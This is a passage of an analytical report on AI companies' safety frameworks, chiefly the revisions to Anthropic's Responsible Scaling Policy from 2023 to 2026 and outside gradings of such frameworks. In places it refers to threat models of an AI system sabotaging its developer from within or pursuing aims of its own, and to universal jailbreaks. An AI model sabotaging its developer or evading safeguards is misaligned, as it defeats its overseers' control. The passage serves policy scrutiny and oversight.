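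The critics' conclusion is therefore too strong, but their argument does show why the cost of rewriting a rule matters. A company that faces an expensive rule can comply, break the rule or rewrite it, and if it cares only about cost it will choose the cheapest option. Suppose compliance would cost Tarn $50 million in lost sales, an open breach $200 million in fines and lost trust, and a rewrite $10 million in bad publicity. Tarn will rewrite the rule. Doubling the fine for a breach would make no difference, but raising the cost of a rewrite above $50 million would make Tarn comply. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks may achieve little if they can easily weaken those frameworks first.

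Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a promise it will not follow. Such honesty reduces safety-washing because the public no longer relies on protection that never existed, but it does not make the company more careful.

### What the published gradings measure

Several groups have tried to grade the frameworks. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed seven criteria, graded from A to F, in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only four companies had published a framework. In SaferAI's much more detailed study, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. One researcher first scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and two others checked the scores for consistency.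 A firm promise earned a higher score than a phrase such as "may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so competitors had already made many of the missing promises. The gap was widest in governance, where the best available commitments would have earned 75 percent and the median was 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

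These scores are low partly because of the criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers call the criteria aspirational. Campos, who criticised the first policies for ignoring those methods, co-wrote the study. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent. The differences between companies are probably more informative than how far each falls short of 100 percent.

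The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and much more than their frameworks. The institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The four indicators on frameworks follow SaferAI's scheme. The table compares the results for the five companies that had published frameworks with SaferAI's scores and with the grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

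| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, frameworks, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The other four companies had no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still received a D-, partly for having safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The Future of Life Institute found that even the frameworks that did exist had "weak teeth".

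Anthropic's grade rose between the two editions, even though it dropped its pause commitment in that time. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited it with a designated responsible officer and outside reviews. The panel was small and had one new member, so a change of this size could be due to chance. Even so, a framework can earn a better grade after losing its most demanding promise.

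Graders who read a framework can tell whether it contains a definite trigger, who may waive a rule, and whether outsiders will get access. If they keep old versions, they can also see when the wording became weaker, as Stelling and colleagues did for xAI and Google DeepMind. They cannot tell whether the company ever gave anything up to follow its rules. A company may do more than it has promised in writing, or less, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, after promising to share its results. Under the SaferAI criteria, a company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to identify anything dangerous. The Future of Life Institute looks at more than the texts, but it has to assume that what companies report is true because it cannot verify it.

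*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) instead scored sixteen companies on how well they had carried out eight promises from 2023. Only five earned credit for reporting safety evaluations. The study concluded that such promises need clear definitions and public verification to influence companies meaningfully. The closest equivalent for the frameworks is the record of individual launches, which shows what the tests found, which safeguards were ready, and whether the company waited.

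## How Anthropic revised its policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy is the oldest of the frameworks, and the company keeps every version online, so outsiders can check what changed. They can find the same rule in two versions and compare what triggers it, what the company must then do and by when, what exceptions apply, and who decides. Replacing "we will" with "we aim to", for example, would turn a promise into something weaker. They can also look for old sentences that have no counterpart in the new text. Since version 2.0, Anthropic has published a changelog of the changes it considers most notable, with its reasons, but the changelog omits some changes that loosened the policy.

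### The promises of version 1.0

In September 2023, Anthropic said that following its system of safety levels implied a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required procedures. It did not write a separate rule about pausing. It said it would test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

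Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before continuing to train an ASL-3 model. The definition was to cover both the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and the evaluations that would give early warning of them. The evaluations later became the subject of a public dispute.

### Version 2.0: a written case instead of fixed tests

The first rewrite took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced" and said the company would still not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

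The largest change was in how Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Under version 1.0, the company chose tests in advance, and a model stayed at ASL-2 until it triggered one. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must argue in writing that the model is far enough below the threshold. It must identify the most likely routes to catastrophe, show by experiment that the model lacks the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker could not get much more capability out of the model, and forecast the model's results in the next round of tests. If the case fails, Anthropic must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

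The revised rule is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic must now apply the higher safeguards when it is unsure whether a model needs them. Anthropic therefore placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in 2025 on inconclusive evidence. But outsiders can no longer tell when the company should have acted, because the policy drops the sixfold margin and gives no number for "sufficiently far" below a threshold. It does still let a model's effective compute grow fourfold between full assessments. If a model is only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may set a lower limit on further training but does not have to.

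Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The company said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also said the science was not mature enough to support a precise margin.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than well. Six months is not a firm limit. Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about the new version, pointed out that a full assessment follows a preliminary check, which the company promises to make only "routinely". They agreed that Anthropic probably meant six months at most, but one was annoyed that such wording made it hard to tell what the company had clearly committed to. The results of a full assessment are "ideally" due about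 a month after the check shows that one is needed.

Anthropic also changed which autonomous abilities required ASL-3. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks would have required it. Version 2.0 instead set a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test further and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. The company said it no longer believed such abilities required ASL-3.

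Anthropic replaced these tasks with a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. To define "dramatically", Anthropic estimated the average yearly growth in effective compute from 2018 to early 2024. Computing power for the largest models had grown 4.2 times a year, better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run had added a factor of roughly 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 35 a year. Two years of such progress in one year would multiply it by 35 squared, or roughly a thousand. This threshold is measurable in principle, but it describes a far more extreme situation than the earlier tasks did.

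The pause commitment also narrowed, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could now approve interim measures instead of delaying a model's release until the required safeguards were ready. A comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, noted that the decision procedure for ordinary launches does not cover these measures. The two officers must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy does not require them to do so before acting. Anthropic must still stop training a new model if it matches or exceeds one that needs ASL-3 security and that security is not in place. Anthropic added that its stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

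Version 2.0 dropped the promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic instead promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. The changelog mentions neither this change nor the interim measures. The omission may be important for a company that depends on investors and large computing contracts, because setting money aside in advance makes a pause easier to afford and therefore more believable.

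Some of the changes made it easier to hold Anthropic to account. In 2023 it had promised a system for reporting breaches only as part of reaching ASL-3, but it now promised to have one immediately, with protection against retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and to notify the US government if a model needed stronger safeguards than ASL-2.

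### The competitor clause

The change that best repays a comparison of the two texts is in a footnote to version 2.0.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct sets it off | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | Any other developer at the frontier |
| What that actor is doing | Scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Passing a capability threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards, so as to pose a serious risk to the world |
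| Why Anthropic may loosen its rules | AI would help in defending against the bad actor | Anthropic would add little to the risk that already exists |
| What it owes governments | To act only in consultation with them | To invest significantly in arguing for US regulation |
| What it owes the public | Its reasons, as far as it can publish them | An admission of the overall risk, including from its own models |

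Version 1.0 describes something close to a war, but under version 2.0 one careless competitor could be enough. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compared the new footnote with the old wording soon after the rewrite, but Anthropic's changelog does not mention the footnote.

Anthropic also changed its justification. In 2023 it had refused to count other companies' models when judging how dangerous its own were, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The new clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Anthropic still measures a model's help with weapons against what people could do in 2023, so it cannot judge its own model harmless because a rival's is dangerous too. But it can now cite a rival's dangerous model as a reason to protect its own dangerous model less well.

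This has some merit, because if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, Anthropic's classifiers prevent less harm than they otherwise would. But if Anthropic drops its safeguards too, an attacker has two unguarded models to try, and other developers may cite Anthropic's decision when they lower their own safeguards. Anthropic kept the clause word for word in versions 2.1 and 2.2, and by version 3.4 it had put its commitments about competitors in a separate appendix.

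### Four shortfalls in the first year

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It reported four failures to meet the full letter of the policy:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
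- Some evaluations left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk to safety. The delay was trivial, and the company had called the autonomy tasks placeholders from the start. The weak elicitation is more worrying because a test that does not let the model reason step by step may miss the ability it is meant to measure. Readers have only the company's word that this probably did not happen.

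Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since no outsider could have discovered that a round of internal tests ran three days late. Its response is less reassuring. It responded to the weak elicitation by tracking such gaps, but in the other three cases it changed the rule, doubling the interval, removing the ambiguity about new tasks and dropping the sixfold margin. It concluded that it needed more flexibility as well as better tracking of its own compliance. None of these rules was holding back a model then, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic changed them to get a product out. But they took up staff time, and the company found it easier to relax them than to comply.

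### Version 2.1: new thresholds and a withdrawn promise

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4. The existing threshold, now called CBRN-3, covered models that could help people with basic technical training. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined such help as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

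Anthropic also split the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 is the ability to automate the entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5 is the thousandfold acceleration. In version 2.0, either ability had required at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had expected to need protection against theft by states as well. The revision kept the ASL-3 requirement for AI R&D-4, despite the mismatched numbers, but dropped the expectation about states. In return, Anthropic committed to explaining in writing what risks such a model would pose if it pursued aims of its own, and how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Previously it had only expected to do this. For AI R&D-5, the minimum rose to ASL-4 security. Together, these changes leave the policy about as strict as before.

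In the changelog, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so a rule built around levels added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. That deadline is much later than the one in version 1.0, which required the warning tests to exist a full level in advance.

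### Did Anthropic define ASL-4?

The withdrawal attracted wide attention only seven weeks later, on 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it. That day, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 first. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

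Mikhail Samin, who had repeated the accusation on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, withdrew it after someone writing for Anthropic told Samin it was false. That person said the policy clearly specified CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release. Samin apologised for trusting the report after only a brief look at the policy's table of contents.

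The retraction went a little too far. Anthropic had not abandoned ASL-4, and the CBRN-4 threshold did lead to it. But AI R&D-4, the other example, required only ASL-3 security, and Anthropic wrote in the policy that it planned to describe the ASL-4 safeguards "in a future update". As Lovely replied, the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the policy did not contain.

Anthropic did have tests for these abilities, but it described them in the report that accompanied the model rather than before training. If a company publishes its tests and the results that would count as a warning before it trains the model, it can't adjust them after seeing the scores. When the tests and results appear together, outsiders can't tell whether the company set the pass mark in advance.

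Lovely also corrected the report to note that a document linked from Anthropic's version history discusses the change. Anthropic's web page announces the new promise to reconsider the thresholds but, unlike the company's changelog, omits the promise it replaced.

Anthropic did not break its policy when it released Claude Opus 4, because it had already formally withdrawn the promise. One reader of the Obsolete report suggested another defence, that the company had adopted ASL-3 only as a precaution, without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. That would probably not have helped under the original wording, which set the deadline at the point when the model triggered the ASL-3 tests. Greenblatt's 2023 forecast that Anthropic would publish both tests and specific safeguards for ASL-4 in time was wrong.

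### Version 2.2: which insiders count

Anthropic had already narrowed the ASL-3 security standard once. In version 1.0 of the policy, it promised that even states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". In version 2.0, it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company from the standard, and described the change as clarifying which attackers were in scope.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised a footnote in its policy, narrowing the insider risks its security standard covers. Anthropic had previously promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote covers only "basic" insider risk and excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone, whatever their skill, who has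 standing access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer requires protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights, and Anthropic did not say how many there are.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave two reasons. The CBRN-3 threshold is about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and the company thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. It therefore thought the few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it saw the main danger as an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

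The argument about AI R&D-4 is reasonable, but the one about weapons is weaker, because a single employee who leaked the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. And if theft hardly matters to the threat, as that argument implies, it is hard to see why CBRN-3 should require a security standard against outside thieves.

The timing drew the sharpest criticism. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new safeguards but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that the company could meet its requirements. Lovely thought this "a more significant walkback" than the change to ASL-4. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard. If it had, it would have had to protect the weights with equally secure interim measures or delete them, and to pause training on any model at least as capable until it met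 the standard. That would have directly tested Habryka's prediction that the security requirements would never stop the company, but Anthropic changed the requirement first.

### The changes side by side

A change counts as tighter in the table if it adds a duty or makes an existing one harder to avoid. Timing is relative to 22 May 2025, when Anthropic first placed a model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3.

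| Change | Direction | Time before Claude Opus 4 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 2.0** | | | |
| Anthropic must show that a model is below a threshold, or treat it as above | Tighter | Seven months | Partly |
| Fixed tests and the sixfold margin removed | Looser | Seven months | Yes |
| Interval between full assessments raised from three months to six | Looser | Seven months | Yes |
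| Autonomy threshold reduced to a checkpoint | Looser | Seven months | Yes |
| AI research threshold added | Tighter | Seven months | Yes |
| Competitor clause widened | Looser | Seven months | No |
| Interim measures allowed in place of a delayed release | Looser | Seven months | No |
| Promise to plan finances for a pause removed | Looser | Seven months | No |
| Targeted attacks by states excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | Seven months | Yes, as a clarification |
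| Protection for staff who report breaches | Tighter | Seven months | In general terms |
| **Version 2.1** | | | |
| Second weapons threshold added | Tighter | Seven weeks | Yes |
| AI research threshold split in two | Neutral | Seven weeks | Yes |
| Promise to define the next level's evaluations withdrawn | Looser | Seven weeks | Yes |
| **Version 2.2** | | | |
| Employees with access to the weights excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | Eight days | Yes |

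## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the end of its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a promise that Anthropic would not train or release a potentially catastrophic model until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which drops that promise. Anthropic now promises to publish its safety plans, assess the risk from its models, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It can still choose to pause, but it promises to delay only in two narrow situations, not whenever its safeguards fall short. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for responsible scaling policies from outside the company in 2023, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite.

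### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

The new policy has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second covers what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The new threshold omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the old one covered. For more dangerous abilities, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends.

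| Ability | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommended to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4, not yet described | ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same argument to a higher standard, with security near RAND level 4 |
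| Doing an entry-level AI researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned models | No such threshold | No such threshold |
| Having the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, for example inside an AI company | No separate threshold | Regular reports on the risk | A strong argument that the models will not do it |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests and published reports | Security near RAND level 4, and controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

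RAND, an American research organisation, rates the security of model weights from one to five. It designed level 4 to withstand most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, though not their top-priority ones. ASL-3 is a lower standard, since Anthropic had already excluded attacks by state programmes that target the company and by employees with access to the weights. So if a model could help an expert team cause something much worse than COVID-19, Anthropic's own promise would not cover theft by a determined state. In the next column, Anthropic says that this situation calls for more.

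Anthropic also stopped defining safeguards by level. It still uses the ASL labels for protections it already has, but it now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Instead of defining safeguards for ASL-4 and above, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make. That leaves room for better methods, though Anthropic admits that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument.

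Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold just as it was becoming relevant. Under version 2.2, if a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show in writing that it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own aims acceptable. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when launching the previous model. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic's regular reports now cover the same danger, but the company no longer has to show that it has made the risk acceptable.

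### When it would still delay

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic promised a delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which the policy defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay.

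The most likely situation falls between the two. Suppose a rival is a few months behind and outsiders cannot tell how good its safeguards are. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to meet the stronger standard or stop, unless it concluded that the rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, it promises no delay, because it cannot show that it has no close rival or that its rival is careful. Doubt about competitors, which did not lift the commitment before, is now enough to lift it. Neither of the two situations covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help people make weapons.

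### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic compared the policy's results with what it had hoped for in 2023. It credited the policy with making its staff treat safeguards as launch requirements, which had produced better classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies had added classifiers for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require published frameworks. But the thresholds had created little agreement about the danger, and governments had not helped with the safeguards that no company could build alone.

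The main reason Anthropic gives for the change is competition. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Christiano and Karnofsky had expressed a similar worry about partial pauses in 2023. But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", and its old policy already had a competitor clause for it, which required Anthropic to admit the overall risk and argue for regulation. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement why it could not have kept the promise and invoked the exception if the situation arose.

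Version 3.0 keeps some of the old conditions for going ahead. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. This is the only case in version 3.0 where the Trust can block a decision to proceed.

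Anthropic's second reason is that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

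This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other companies and governments. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own rule, which already told it to assume the worst when it was unsure. That rule worked in May 2025, when the company put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 even though the evidence was inconclusive. But Anthropic could apply ASL-3 without pausing. If the next level required a pause, an inconclusive test could stop the company for as long as the uncertainty lasted, and a company in that position would be tempted to interpret the evidence as more reassuring than it was.

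That temptation is the third reason, and Williams and Freund reported that Anthropic has acknowledged it. Under the new policy, declaring that a model has crossed a threshold has much milder consequences. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models, in a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). This fits Anthropic's argument, although the filing was an amended prospectus for investors, and companies have legal reasons to be frank in those. Anthropic could also have let somebody outside the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every leading developer.

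Finally, Anthropic argues that the highest levels of security are beyond any single company. It cites RAND's finding that level 5, which would stop even top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. But Anthropic itself recommends roughly level 4 for its most dangerous category of model, and RAND's finding does not show that a company could not reach that level. Level 4 may still be too expensive for a company whose rivals do without it, but that is again a problem of competition.

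Politics made all of this harder. Anthropic wrote in February that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of its scaling policy. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a lax definition of ASL-4 would have let it keep a meaningless pause commitment on paper, and few outsiders would have noticed.

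### Was the promise ever real?

Habryka bet in 2023 that Anthropic would never have to pause. Version 3.0 supports him under the terms he set, because the new commitments are not clearly stronger than the old ones. It also supports Campos and Wasil, who had warned that the promises would not hold up under competition, though Anthropic was acting on a forecast and did not claim that any rival had already forced the change.

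The best defence of Anthropic is that its plan, like the one Hubinger described in 2023, had always relied on governments to take over before the company's promises became hard to keep. Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that it had hoped to coordinate with governments once models reached the higher thresholds. On this view, the company is honestly admitting that the government part of the plan is late. But people who relied on the promise in the meantime had little reason to think it would lapse if governments did not legislate, because Anthropic had written it as a company commitment, with exceptions, and had never made it conditional on legislation.

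In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that even if Anthropic kept to everything in the policy, it had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left about which models to release. He pointed out that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. He sympathised with Anthropic's difficulty in naming every red line in advance but thought it a bad sign that the company could not name any.

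Mowshowitz's more interesting objection concerns trust. He expected the policy to lead Anthropic to do roughly what it already believed was right, and saw little in it that would constrain a company that cares about the safety of its models, as it understands the risks. If he is right, readers learn something about Anthropic's intentions but gain little protection if those intentions change or its understanding of the risks is wrong. He thought the most important parts were the regular reports, the published plans, and the points at which executives, the board or the Trust could stop a big advance. Even so, he did not think the company untrustworthy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written in October, Mowshowitz (2026) credited it with a relatively strong safety culture but called that culture inadequate.

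Williams and Freund were less critical, because they preferred honesty about the company's limits to a promise that they doubted it would keep.

Amodei still defends the strategy he described in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he thinks developers now need to slow down, and he wants legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By November he could point to a White House accord that recommended deeper access for outside evaluators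 across the industry, so the political climate had improved somewhat since February.

Anthropic can also hold a model back without having promised to. Late that month, it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to work on safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### Risk Reports

The main replacement for the old stopping rule is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Under version 3.0, the report covers every public model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic must describe how a model might cause it, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. It must say when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify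 that risk.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide how to act on it. No level of risk in a report automatically stops a launch. If Anthropic changes a safeguard it has described, it must either reverse the change or report it. It also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The company's officers, the board or the Trust can decide that this is the case. In that case, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must see an almost complete text. Anthropic may restrict what they publish only to protect confidential information.

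Anthropic has also commissioned reviews that the policy did not require. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the first Risk Report, questioned Anthropic's use of a survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR reviewed both the late April text and a version with the changes Anthropic was expected to make. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by then Anthropic had the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

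For the second report, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the report itself, and they expected different terms in future. Even an unused veto makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsh one.

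That second report appeared on 14 August 2026 and ran to 186 pages. According to a blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk ratings in two of the report's four areas. The rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests.

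In the report, Anthropic also admitted that for eleven months it had run about 133 million contractor conversations with its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. It also revealed an internal model that it had no plans to release. Outsiders would probably not have learned of either without the report.

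In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports at first and that "it turns out I was wrong". He found some of the disclosures alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to publish them all. His praise depends on the company not leaving out the worst mistakes, which readers cannot check. The reports inform outsiders but give them no power to stop a launch.

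### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The changes tightened it mainly on who sees and checks the Risk Reports, and loosened it mainly on what counts as crossing a threshold.

The clearest improvement came on 29 April with version 3.2, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report at any time, even when the policy does not otherwise require one. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly and get its approval of the reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the Trust. But the review may be private, and the Trust still cannot stop a launch based on the findings.

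The definition of the AI research threshold changed twice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the comparison with 2018 to 2024 and set two conditions, either of which would meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI doubles the overall pace of progress, compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

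The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), made the second condition harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. As a simplified example, suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year. Chips then become scarce, and growth would fall to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, because threefold growth would take two years to multiply effective compute by nine. This could have counted as crossing the threshold under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4, because twice the earlier pace would be 81-fold growth in a year.

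Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. This is reasonable if the obstacles that slowed progress are permanent, but if they are temporary, as a chip shortage might be, progress will accelerate when they ease and the company will have had less warning. Even under the narrower definition, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later.

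Version 3.3, in May, had redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, making it easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a team, such as a moderately funded one with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new definition, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a project would otherwise need to recruit. It must be able to do this from the weapon's design to its use, for a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes.

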